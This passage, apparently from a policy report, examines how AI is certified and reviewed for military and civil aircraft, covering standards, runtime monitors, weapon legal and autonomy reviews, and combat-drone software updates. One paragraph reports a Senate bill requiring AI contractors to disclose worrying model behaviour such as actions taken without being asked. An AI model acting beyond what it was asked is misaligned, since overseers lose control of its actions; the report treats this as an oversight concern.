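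The first version's limited scope matters more than a few months' delay. It covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples labelled with the right answer. Frontier models learn mostly by predicting text and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good results. The committee plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, but it will only analyse the gaps.

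The first version also covers only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, report that the committee has not yet agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. The first version will have taken more than seven years. If an extension to level A started in 2027 and took as long, it would arrive in about 2034, and a manufacturer would still have to develop and certify a system under it. This estimate is rough, because the committee can build on its earlier work but levels A and B are harder.

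The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is instead concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on how the finished model performs. The FAA wants measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. It also wants evidence that the data cover the full range of valid inputs. This approach might suit a closed frontier model a little better, because an outsider can measure a model without knowing how a company trained it, but the requirement for complete data would remain a problem.

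### Europe's rules

EASA, which approves civil aircraft in the European Union, is writing regulations at the same time. It published its first proposal, which sets out general rules, on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

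EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has, on a scale separate from design assurance levels. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works with a person and can act under supervision, and Level 3 AI acts with little or no human intervention. According to Unmanned Airspace, the November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and defers generative AI, which includes today's frontier models.

The proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system can be. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that learning must take place offline and that new versions may enter service only through "controlled and documented change processes". An operator could replace a model under these rules, but probably not every time an AI company releases a new one.

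EASA published a draft of its next concept paper on 3 June 2026 and consulted on it until 12 August. The paper is guidance and not yet law. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or not involved (EASA, 2026). Such operations are closer to what a military drone does.

One of Halldale's interviewees, the head of training at a flight school, says that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 systems, and none in the less autonomous half of Level 3, before 2035, and no fully autonomous systems until 2050. The 2035 date looks late for Level 2, since the November proposal already contains rules for it. The dates are at least a reason not to assume that an AI that flies an airliner without supervision will be approved soon after the technology works.

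### What has been shown to work

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, and has agreed on how one small neural network can comply. Collins Aerospace designed the network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation does little harm. The company described the network, its data, its training and its test results, and the FAA accepted this kind of evidence for several types of equipment.

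Christensen and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, cite work that found machine learning compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for selected functions, including reading runway signs. They conclude that the standard methods are insufficient above that level.

Mathematical proof can establish safety properties of small neural networks. Researchers proved ten such properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps uncrewed aircraft from colliding with others. Those networks had about 300 neurons each, and the time a proof takes can grow exponentially with the network's size. The proofs covered only selected properties, such as warning when another aircraft is close, and did not show that the network always gives the best advice.

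Levy and Perl propose statistical checks for larger networks. Their method makes many small random changes to an input, records how close the network comes to a wrong answer, and uses the results to estimate how often it would be wrong. On small networks its estimates came within one percentage point of the exact answer, in under 16 minutes instead of hours. But the method assumes that the results follow a bell curve, and this assumption sometimes fails, including in some tests of language models on text with typing errors. An error of one percentage point is also far larger than a target failure rate of one in a billion.

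Christensen and colleagues tested a way to correct a network's known errors. In its original form, ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, looks up its advice in a table of hundreds of gigabytes, far too large for current aircraft computers. They trained small networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified public versions, and the best designs got at least 97 per cent of the entries right. A second, much smaller table, called a safety net, stores the correct answers for the rest. The computer checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there. The combination matches the original at every point in the table and takes up a small fraction of the memory.

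This works because a table of right answers already exists. The team could compare the network with the table at every point, although the network's behaviour between the points needs a separate argument. The full versions of ACAS X are also up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones. No such table exists for a frontier model that plans a mission, so nobody could build the safety net.

### Monitors that take over

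A runtime monitor is a simple conventional program that checks what the neural network does without needing a list of right answers. If the aircraft is about to fly too low, turn too hard or leave its permitted area, the monitor switches control to a conventional backup. Engineers can then certify the monitor and the backup to a high level and set less strict requirements for the network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US transport department report, lists runtime monitoring as one way to reduce the risk, but concludes that aviation still needs new standards and better methods.

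Suppose a learned component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in a million. Together they would fail once in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic as before, the monitor would have to catch about 3 million simulated errors without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one in a million. A test of that size is quite feasible.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the network and the monitor is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. A bad altitude sensor could cause both to fail at once. Butler and Finelli found much the same problem with separately written versions of the same software. The simulated errors also have to resemble the ones the network will make in use.

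Monitors suit some weapons better than others. An aircraft with plenty of height can level off and fly home, but a missile two seconds from impact has few safe alternatives. A monitor that is too cautious will also keep interrupting a pilot or drone that needs to fly close to the ground. Monitors can check height and speed much more easily than whether a target is the right one. Even so, using a monitor is probably the most realistic way to let a large model influence an aircraft's flight in the next few years. The model could propose a route, and simple certified code could reject any route that was unsafe to fly.

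### How military authorities can accept the risk

Civil certification rules do not bind military aircraft, so armed forces approve their own. The US Air Force, Navy and Army each have an airworthiness authority. They share a handbook of criteria, MIL-HDBK-516, and a programme can often use compliance with DO-178C as its evidence for software. The European Defence Agency has helped Europe's national authorities agree on common requirements and a handbook of criteria based largely on the American one.

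A military official can knowingly accept a risk, whereas a civil regulator that finds a serious shortfall normally withholds approval until the manufacturer fixes it or provides the same safety another way. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, a programme rates each hazard by its severity and probability, and the rating determines how senior an official must sign for it. The service's top acquisition official signs for the highest risks. Britain gives similar responsibility to named senior officers, who must show that they have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

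The severity of a drone's software failure depends heavily on where the drone is flying. MIL-STD-882E counts a death or a loss of at least $10 million as catastrophic, and a loss under $100,000 without significant injury as negligible. Software that crashes a $50,000 drone on an empty test range therefore causes a negligible loss, but the same crash in a crowd is catastrophic if it kills someone. A service can often reduce the hazard by restricting where the drone flies, without waiting for a better way to certify neural networks.

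In 2023, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take control, so the tests fell far short of approval for ordinary squadrons. But they show how quickly software can change when a military authority accepts the risk of an experiment.

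The official who accepts a risk still needs to estimate its probability. For a new neural network, that estimate may be little more than a guess. A service may be willing to rely on a guess for a cheap drone over a battlefield, but probably not for a crewed bomber or a large drone that flies in the same airspace as airliners.

### Certifying the pipeline

The US Air Force wants to speed up its own approvals. At a conference in July 2026, Lily Arcusa, its technical airworthiness authority, described a process that skips criteria irrelevant to a particular aircraft and moves lower-risk work to the programme offices. Colonel Paul Tinker, deputy head of the directorate for transport and tanker aircraft, went further and argued for "certifying the pipeline, not the product", according to *LCID 2026* (2026), an account by AFLCMC, the centre that manages the service's aircraft programmes.

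The pipeline is the set of tools, tests and reviews that every new version of the software passes through. Tinker proposed that an authority approve the pipeline once, so that new versions that passed through it would need little or no separate approval. This could cut the time between updates from years to weeks, especially for mission software that is separate from flight software. Tinker made the proposal in a panel discussion and suggested the lighter, risk-based treatment for non-critical software. The account of the discussion does not describe how the Air Force would apply the proposal to flight-critical software or to AI.

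DO-178C already relies heavily on evidence about the process, so approving a pipeline is a smaller change than it may seem. But a team following DO-178C produces that evidence for the specific version that will fly, and repeats the work that any change affects. An approved pipeline depends more on automated tests, which catch only the errors that someone thought to test for.

That is a serious weakness for neural networks, because two training runs with the same code and slightly different data can produce models that score equally well but behave differently in rare situations. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests, the test results gradually become less predictive of how it will perform elsewhere. The FAA's objection to ED-324, that a good process does not guarantee a good model, applies at least as strongly here.

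More frequent releases also make gaps in testing more dangerous. Suppose one in every 200 updates that a test pipeline approves is dangerous (an invented figure). If 100 systems each get one update a year, a dangerous update is released about once every two years. With monthly updates, about six are released every year. To update 12 times as often at the same risk, a service must either reduce the rate to one in 2,400 or be able to detect and withdraw dangerous versions before they do much harm.

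Moving approvals to programme offices creates a conflict of interest, because the people responsible for the schedule would also judge whether the software was safe enough. GAO found that those offices are losing staff, which increases the risk.

The Air Force could approve how its own engineers install and test a frontier model, but the AI company chooses the data and does the training, and may change both from one model to the next. The Air Force would have to treat each new model as a new product and test it on cases that neither the company nor the programme's developers had seen.

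## Reviewing weapon safety, legality and autonomy

Airworthiness officials decide whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly. If the aircraft carries a weapon or is one, other officials have to decide whether troops can handle it safely, whether the law allows its use, how much it may do without a person, and whether it works in combat. The Pentagon publishes very little about how long these reviews take, but it is easier to find out which ones have to be reopened for a new AI model and which ones a defence secretary can waive.

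### Safety analysis and explosives boards

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's safety standard, grades software by how much control it has, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a software error. A model that steers a munition, with no time for anyone to intervene, gets the highest grade, while one that only gives an operator information gets a much lower grade.

The grade and the worst possible accident together determine how much work the safety engineers must do. If an accident could kill someone, the model that steers the munition falls into the strictest class, so the engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. They don't have to analyse the design and code of the model that only informs an operator.

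Engineers cannot check a neural network's parameters line by line as they would code, but the standard does not ban the weapon for that reason. If a programme skips any of the work required in the strictest class, it must record a high risk, which the service's top acquisition official must accept. A model that is hard to analyse therefore needs a more senior official to accept its risk, which presumably takes longer. The programme must also keep the analysis current throughout the weapon's life, so it has to revisit the analysis for every hazard a new model could affect.

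Each service has its own explosives safety boards, such as the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. These boards rely largely on physical tests, in which teams drop a munition from 12 metres, set fire to it and shoot at it. A fuze normally needs two independent safeguards against arming by accident. A new target detector does not affect these tests or safeguards unless the software helps decide when the fuze arms. If a drone maker expects to replace the AI often, it therefore has a good reason to leave arming to a simple, separate circuit.

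### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States never ratified it, but has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Senior lawyers in each US military service decide whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering and whether troops can direct it at military targets. They judge the weapon by its intended use and do not try to foresee every misuse.

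A lawyer can assess a new bullet from its design and from tests of the wounds it causes. An AI-guided weapon is harder to assess because its accuracy depends on where troops use it. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. In a desert with 90 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, about one in 850 of the vehicles it identifies as military would be civilian. On a road with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, more than half would be. The same model could be lawful to use on its own in the desert but not on the road, so lawyers need to know the intended setting and see test results from somewhere similar. Engineers may not have those results until late in development.

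The services seldom publish how long a legal review takes. A new model generally needs another review if it changes the weapon's intended use or expected effects. A model that detects the same types of tank more accurately might need little more than a note to the file, but one that also targets people would need a new legal review.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the first version, issued in November 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged.

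An autonomous weapon that requires senior review needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A working group of policy, technical, testing and legal staff helps decide which weapons need the review and looks for problems beforehand, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

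The officials want evidence that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It should stay within the time and area its commander intended, and stop the attack or ask for instructions if it cannot. The Pentagon does not publish how long the reviews take.

The 2023 version of the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define them clearly. It does not require a person to approve every attack, although people often assume it does. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), for example, suggests that an update might retain "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", which the 2023 version does not contain.

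Many weapons that use AI do not need the senior review. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, as are some supervised defences, such as a ship's guns against incoming missiles. A drone that flies itself into a target its operator has marked would probably be exempt. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because people decide what to hit, so frontier models have reached the battlefield without needing this review.

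People cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions for that reason. A small change in wording could add or remove two senior reviews for a whole class of drones.

A new version of an approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, mission, operating environment or targets differ substantially from those already approved. "Substantially" leaves as much room for judgment as "significant" does in the rules for network security approvals. If officials counted every new model as a substantial change, three senior Pentagon officials would have to meet several times a year for each weapon. Even without another senior review, the programme has to test that the new software has not broken anything that worked before.

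### Operational testing

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. By then the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in combat with deadly results, and the Sergeant York air defence gun had embarrassed the Army, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The services' test agencies run the trials, while the director approves the test plans for important programmes and tells Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works.

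By law, a major weapon cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, and a computer simulation alone does not count. The length of this testing varies widely. The F-35's tests lasted from December 2018 to September 2023, largely because a simulator the testers needed was years late.

Programmes attribute some delays to testing that are due to fixing the problems tests found. In December 2025, GAO reported that problems discovered in tests had contributed to delays, but that better testing could help deliver weapons faster. It recommended involving testers from the start and testing in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five and not at all with one.

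The legal requirement for operational testing applies to the decision to begin full production, so it is poorly suited to software that keeps changing. A weapon could pass with one model and receive another a month later. Policy and the programme's test plan mostly determine whether the tests are repeated.

### Which reviews the Pentagon can waive

| Review | Who decides | Basis in the US | Does a new model reopen it? |
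|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | An official whose rank depends on the risk | Policy | Yes, for the hazards it affects |
| Explosives safety | Boards in each service | Mostly policy | Only if it affects arming or firing |
| Legality | Senior lawyers in each service | Policy, but the law of war applies anyway | If the intended use or effects change |
| Autonomy | Three senior officials, twice | Policy | If it differs substantially from the approved version |
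| Operational testing | Service testers, with a director who reports to Congress | Statute for major weapons | Often a matter of policy after full production begins |

Only Congress can remove a requirement set by statute, but the Pentagon can change its own policy with a memorandum. The January 2026 AI strategy that set the 30-day target also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not fixed by law. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that the board's authority covers testing, contracting and hiring. On paper, the board can therefore waive most of the requirements in the table.

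Directive 3000.09 also lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review. If the Pentagon abolished legal reviews, an unlawful weapon would still be unlawful, but commanders might not find out until they had used it.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and required a review of the directive every year after that. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one and, according to Small Wars Journal, dropped the earlier memorandum's several layers of review before deployment. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while assuring that AI is reliable and controllable.

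A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, objecting to a rapid update and asking what would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026). By early December, three months after the deadline, no updated directive had appeared in public, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to the rules. Annual reviews could help the policy keep up with AI, but a weapon that takes five years to develop might have to satisfy several versions of the policy.

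NSPM-11 also gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The methods go to White House officials before publication, so they may already exist. Another provision could slow updates. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, whereas companies often update commercial AI services without asking their customers.

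In late September, Hegseth issued new guidance on buying and using counter-drone weapons, and by 5 November he had replaced it with a "corrected copy". Under the corrected copy, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The new version keeps legal reviews but changes how they reach the Pentagon's general counsel, and it drops a line about who would help coordinate a fielding review. A company that had planned its approvals around the September text would have had to revise its plan within six weeks.

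The people who approve autonomous weapons may change too. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to be operating by 1 October 2027, with some of the powers of a military service. Its planners are due to discuss the necessary laws with Congress by the end of December. They say the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

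### Fewer people to do the reviews

A defence secretary cannot abolish a review required by statute, but can decide how many people work on it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop its "non-statutory" functions and cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. He ended its contractor support within seven days, Scanlon reported. Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year. He wrote that the office slowed the department's deployment of the best systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

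The office's list of programmes to oversee shrank from 265 to 173, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) about GAO's findings. The Army's new rifle was among those dropped, according to POGO. The number of authorised civilian posts fell faster than the number of programmes, so the load rose from about two programmes per post to nearly six. The actual increase was somewhat smaller, because a government-wide pause in layoffs in November 2025 let staffing partly recover.

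GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programmes. Its staff warned that the services could use the middle tier and other fast routes to avoid tests required by law.

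The office that promotes responsible use of AI is also short of staff. It had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which reports on a GAO review published in October. In that review, *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO describes the office as writing guidance and tools, which the services implement. The office does not approve weapons, so the vacancies probably don't delay any particular weapon and are more likely to leave programmes without help.

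There are signs that this has happened. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. For four of the projects, officials said that no requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. For three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the projects included weapons for recognising targets. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to give a rate for the whole department.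 The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing.

Whether understaffing causes delay depends on whether a thorough review is compulsory. A hypothetical office with 10 reviewers, each working 48 weeks a year, could do 40 thorough reviews a year if each took 12 person-weeks. That would be enough for 36 requests a year. With three reviewers, it could do only 12. If every weapon still had to have a thorough review, 24 requests would be left over after the first year, and a new one would have to wait two years. If every review had to finish on time instead, each would get only four person-weeks, and a forecaster who looked only at the dates would see no delay and miss the drop in thoroughness.

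### The dispute over speed

Supporters of speed argue that delay leads to more deaths and a loss of military advantage. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). Suppose, for example, that a unit launches 100 drones a week and better guidance would raise the share that hit from 15 to 75 per cent, roughly the gain that CSIS reported from Ukraine. A 10-week review would then mean 600 fewer hits.

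Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were worth removing, but object that the Pentagon has not built up the staff and test facilities to evaluate what it now deploys so quickly. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, they argue, its operators learn to distrust it and bypass it in the field, and the time saved in approval is lost. They add that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which suggests that removing approvals was not enough.

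Their evidence for distrust is fairly weak. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, but it dates from 2025, and recalling obscure facts is a different task from recognising a tank. They also warn that fluent answers with precise coordinates will make operators trust AI too much, which is nearly the opposite worry. Both could be right if people trust a model until they see it fail badly. So far, though, Pentagon staff have adopted GenAI.mil and Maven in large numbers and show little sign of avoiding them.

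Kane and Chaudhry also criticize NSPM-11 for not naming an office responsible for assurance or directing money to it. This is a little harsh, since the memorandum does assign officials to write test methods and an assurance strategy. But it makes no one responsible for testing each new model and provides no new money for that testing.

The disagreement is partly about how often an unreviewed model has a serious flaw. Suppose a 10-week review would catch a flaw that would otherwise make troops abandon the model for 40 weeks. Skipping the review would give troops more weeks of use on average if the chance of such a flaw is below one in four. The chance would have to be lower, perhaps far lower, to justify skipping the review once we also count the people the flaw might kill. Nobody has published good estimates of these chances for military AI, and the understaffed offices are best placed to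 collect them.

Congress could limit the Pentagon's discretion over autonomous weapons. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence act that would write the existing review of these weapons into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require ways for an operator to stop a weapon, and a record of failures and near misses. It would also give new duties to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon, and the association called the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

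A second Senate bill, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would apply to AI companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The companies would have to disclose any worrying model behaviour, such as actions a model took without being asked, and who has access to their models' parameters. They would also have to report security incidents within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

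The bill would not make the Pentagon wait for a review before using a model, so it should add little delay. It might shorten testing, because reviewers would know where a model had already failed. The bill was still a proposal on 8 October, and the Pentagon would have 180 days after passage to write the regulations. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

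## Updating mission software without recertifying the aircraft

The US Air Force wants to update the AI on its new combat drones without repeating flight certification each time, so it keeps the software that flies the aircraft separate from the software that decides where to go and what to do there. The approach has worked in test flights, but the drones have not yet entered operational service.

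### How the separation works

A drone that a fighter pilot sends to search an area for enemy aircraft carries both flight software and mission autonomy software. The flight software keeps the drone level, runs the engine and handles take-off and landing. The aircraft's manufacturer writes it, an airworthiness authority approves it, and engineers then change it as little as possible. The mission autonomy software turns the pilot's order into a route, a formation and a plan for using the sensors, and the Air Force expects to replace it often.

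The simplest barrier between the two programs is a separate computer for each, as on Auterion's board. Engineers can also divide one computer into partitions. The operating system then gives each program its own memory, which the other cannot overwrite, and a fixed share of processor time. For example, the flight software might get the first 8 milliseconds of every 20-millisecond cycle, so the drone could still circle or fly home by itself if the mission software froze. The operating system has to meet the same standard as the flight software, because an error in it could crash the aircraft.

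The mission software can only send the flight software messages in a fixed format, such as "fly to this point at this height and speed", and receive reports on position, fuel and faults. It cannot move the rudder or open the throttle itself. The flight software checks each message before acting on it. If the mission software commands a descent to 200 feet where the minimum is 1,000 feet, the flight software rejects the command or levels off at 1,000 feet, much as a runtime monitor would.

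The case for skipping recertification depends on engineers showing once that the flight software keeps the aircraft safe whatever messages it receives, including nonsensical ones. A new neural network may send bad messages, but the flight software can already handle them, so the original evidence remains valid.

An aircraft's certification remains valid after a mission software update only if the flight software checks for every way in which the mission software's orders could endanger the aircraft. Two drones can each stay within every limit on height and speed and still collide. Mission software could keep a drone on patrol until it lacks the fuel to return, unless the flight software also checks fuel. Engineers can add these checks, but each one is flight-critical software, which is slow to certify and change.

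The Air Force is inconsistent about how much recertification it expects to avoid. Its July 2026 announcement, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, promises updates "without impacting airworthiness". A month earlier, Liu and Noble (2026), in *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, claimed only "reduced airworthiness impacts" for autonomy software, but "no airworthiness impacts" for a related standard that covers sensors and other mission equipment. The more cautious wording seems right for autonomy software because, unlike a radar display, it steers the aircraft.

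### What engineers still have to test

Even if an update leaves the aircraft safe to fly, the new mission software may perform worse than the old version. Engineers have to check that it sends valid messages, fits in memory and finishes its calculations in time. They also have to check that it still keeps formation, avoids no-fly zones and obeys a recall in every situation the old version handled. A simulator can cover much of this, but the 412th Test Wing still validates the system in flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026).

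The software company cannot complete an update alone. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that the aircraft manufacturers are responsible for integrating the mission software with the flight software. Fighter pilots who direct the drones may also need retraining when an update changes how the drones behave. A large enough change could require new network security approval or another senior review under Directive 3000.09.

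Published figures for the speed of software changes measure different things. An official told Military Embedded Systems that replacing a human-machine interface once took four months and now takes under five hours. That figure comes from a laboratory and covers the operator's controls, not the drone's behaviour in combat. Ben Bradley of Shield AI, which makes autonomy software, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* that moving its product to a new aircraft takes just weeks.

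Shield AI's first flight on one of the new drones took longer to arrange. The company had reportedly won its place in the programme by September 2025 and flew in late February 2026. Its engineers spent several months before the flight working with the aircraft's manufacturer, Anduril, according to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026). Some of that time was probably spent waiting for the aircraft, which first flew at the end of October. A Navy project with Shield AI took 16 months to reach a fully autonomous target-drone mission beyond its operator's sight, NAVAIR (2026) reports. No operational squadron has the drones yet, so none of these figures measures the time from finished code to a routine update in such a squadron.

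### Why weapon release is the hard case

Before a missile launch, simple software can check the drone's height and speed. It is harder to check that the target is an enemy aircraft, because the sensor information about the target usually comes through the mission software. An update that makes this software mistake more airliners for bombers could therefore pass every check at the interface. Unlike a wrong turn, the resulting launch could not be reversed.

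The main safeguard is the human flight leader, who would "verify and consent to any weapons employment", according to an older article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the flight leader may see the target only as the mission software presents it. An update that changes which aircraft the software labels as hostile therefore also changes the information the flight leader relies on. The Air Force would then need new tests with decoys, civilian traffic and jamming, even though the flight software was unchanged. An update that only improves formation flying could skip most of these tests if target identification is in a separate module.

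Some weapon tests do not need repeating when a drone gets a new AI model. For example, engineers have to show that a missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and does not strike it. Whether it does depends on the aircraft's shape, speed and angle, so engineers need to test this again only if the new model leads the drone to launch missiles in conditions outside those already tested.

Common interfaces can also speed up connecting a weapon to an aircraft. Liu and Noble estimate that this takes 1.5 years for a weapon that meets the Air Force's standard and 7.5 years for one that does not, with most of the saving in software development. They work for the group that promotes the standards, so they may overstate the saving, and their estimate does not cover the decision to fire.

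Mission software is harder to separate from flight-control software in a missile than in an aircraft, because the guidance software that picks the path to the target also steers the missile. Nine programmes use the Air Force's open standard for munitions, but the guidance software replacement that Liu and Noble describe took place in a simulation.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The main test of this design is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a jet-powered drone that accompanies crewed fighters. In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build competing prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October.

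The interface between flight and mission software is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. The government owns it, so an aircraft manufacturer cannot shut out rival software companies by keeping its connections secret. The Air Force made the architecture public in July 2026. A common interface also means companies have fewer connections to write. Linking six software products to four types of aircraft would take 24 custom connections, but only ten with a shared standard, one for each product and each aircraft. The Air Force would still have to test the pairings it planned to use.

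The first flights with this arrangement took place in February 2026. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software controlled the YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground gave it commands, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). On 24 February, Shield AI's Hivemind flew the YFQ-44A through a series of tests. The aircraft then switched in flight to Anduril's own Lattice software and repeated them, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported.

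The switch was good evidence that one aircraft can run software from two companies, but there was less evidence that one company's software can fly both aircraft. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's official page, states that Sidekick and Hivemind have each flown both manufacturers' prototypes. But Bradley said at the time that Hivemind had flown General Atomics' YFQ-42A only in simulation. Hivemind had flown the older MQ-20, on which the YFQ-42A is based, and later flew a Northrop Grumman test aircraft.

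In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft, now called the FQ-42 and FQ-44, four months ahead of schedule. It bought the software separately, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are in a pool of companies that can sell it mission software for six years. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month competitions. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

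The contracts give software companies a reason to keep improving their products. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs, and it can license software from any of the six companies at any point. This openness has already helped Anduril, whose Lattice software was not under consideration for the first batch of drones in February but was one of the three funded products by June. Choosing a main supplier could weaken the competition, though, because that company would learn from operational flights while its rivals might have to pay for their own development.

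The aircraft have progressed quickly since then. A CCA first launched a live AIM-120 air-to-air missile in July (Udinmwen, 2026, *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions*). An F-22 pilot first controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit in October (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). In November, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). A YFQ-42A then fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

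### What kind of AI flies the drones

The companies publish little about how their software works. Shield AI says that Hivemind can reroute around no-fly zones, avoid obstacles and respond to unexpected conditions. Software like this usually combines conventional planning code with specialised neural networks. Developers probably train some of those networks by reinforcement learning in a simulator. In 2021 Shield AI bought Heron Systems, which had trained an agent this way. That agent beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights in 2020.

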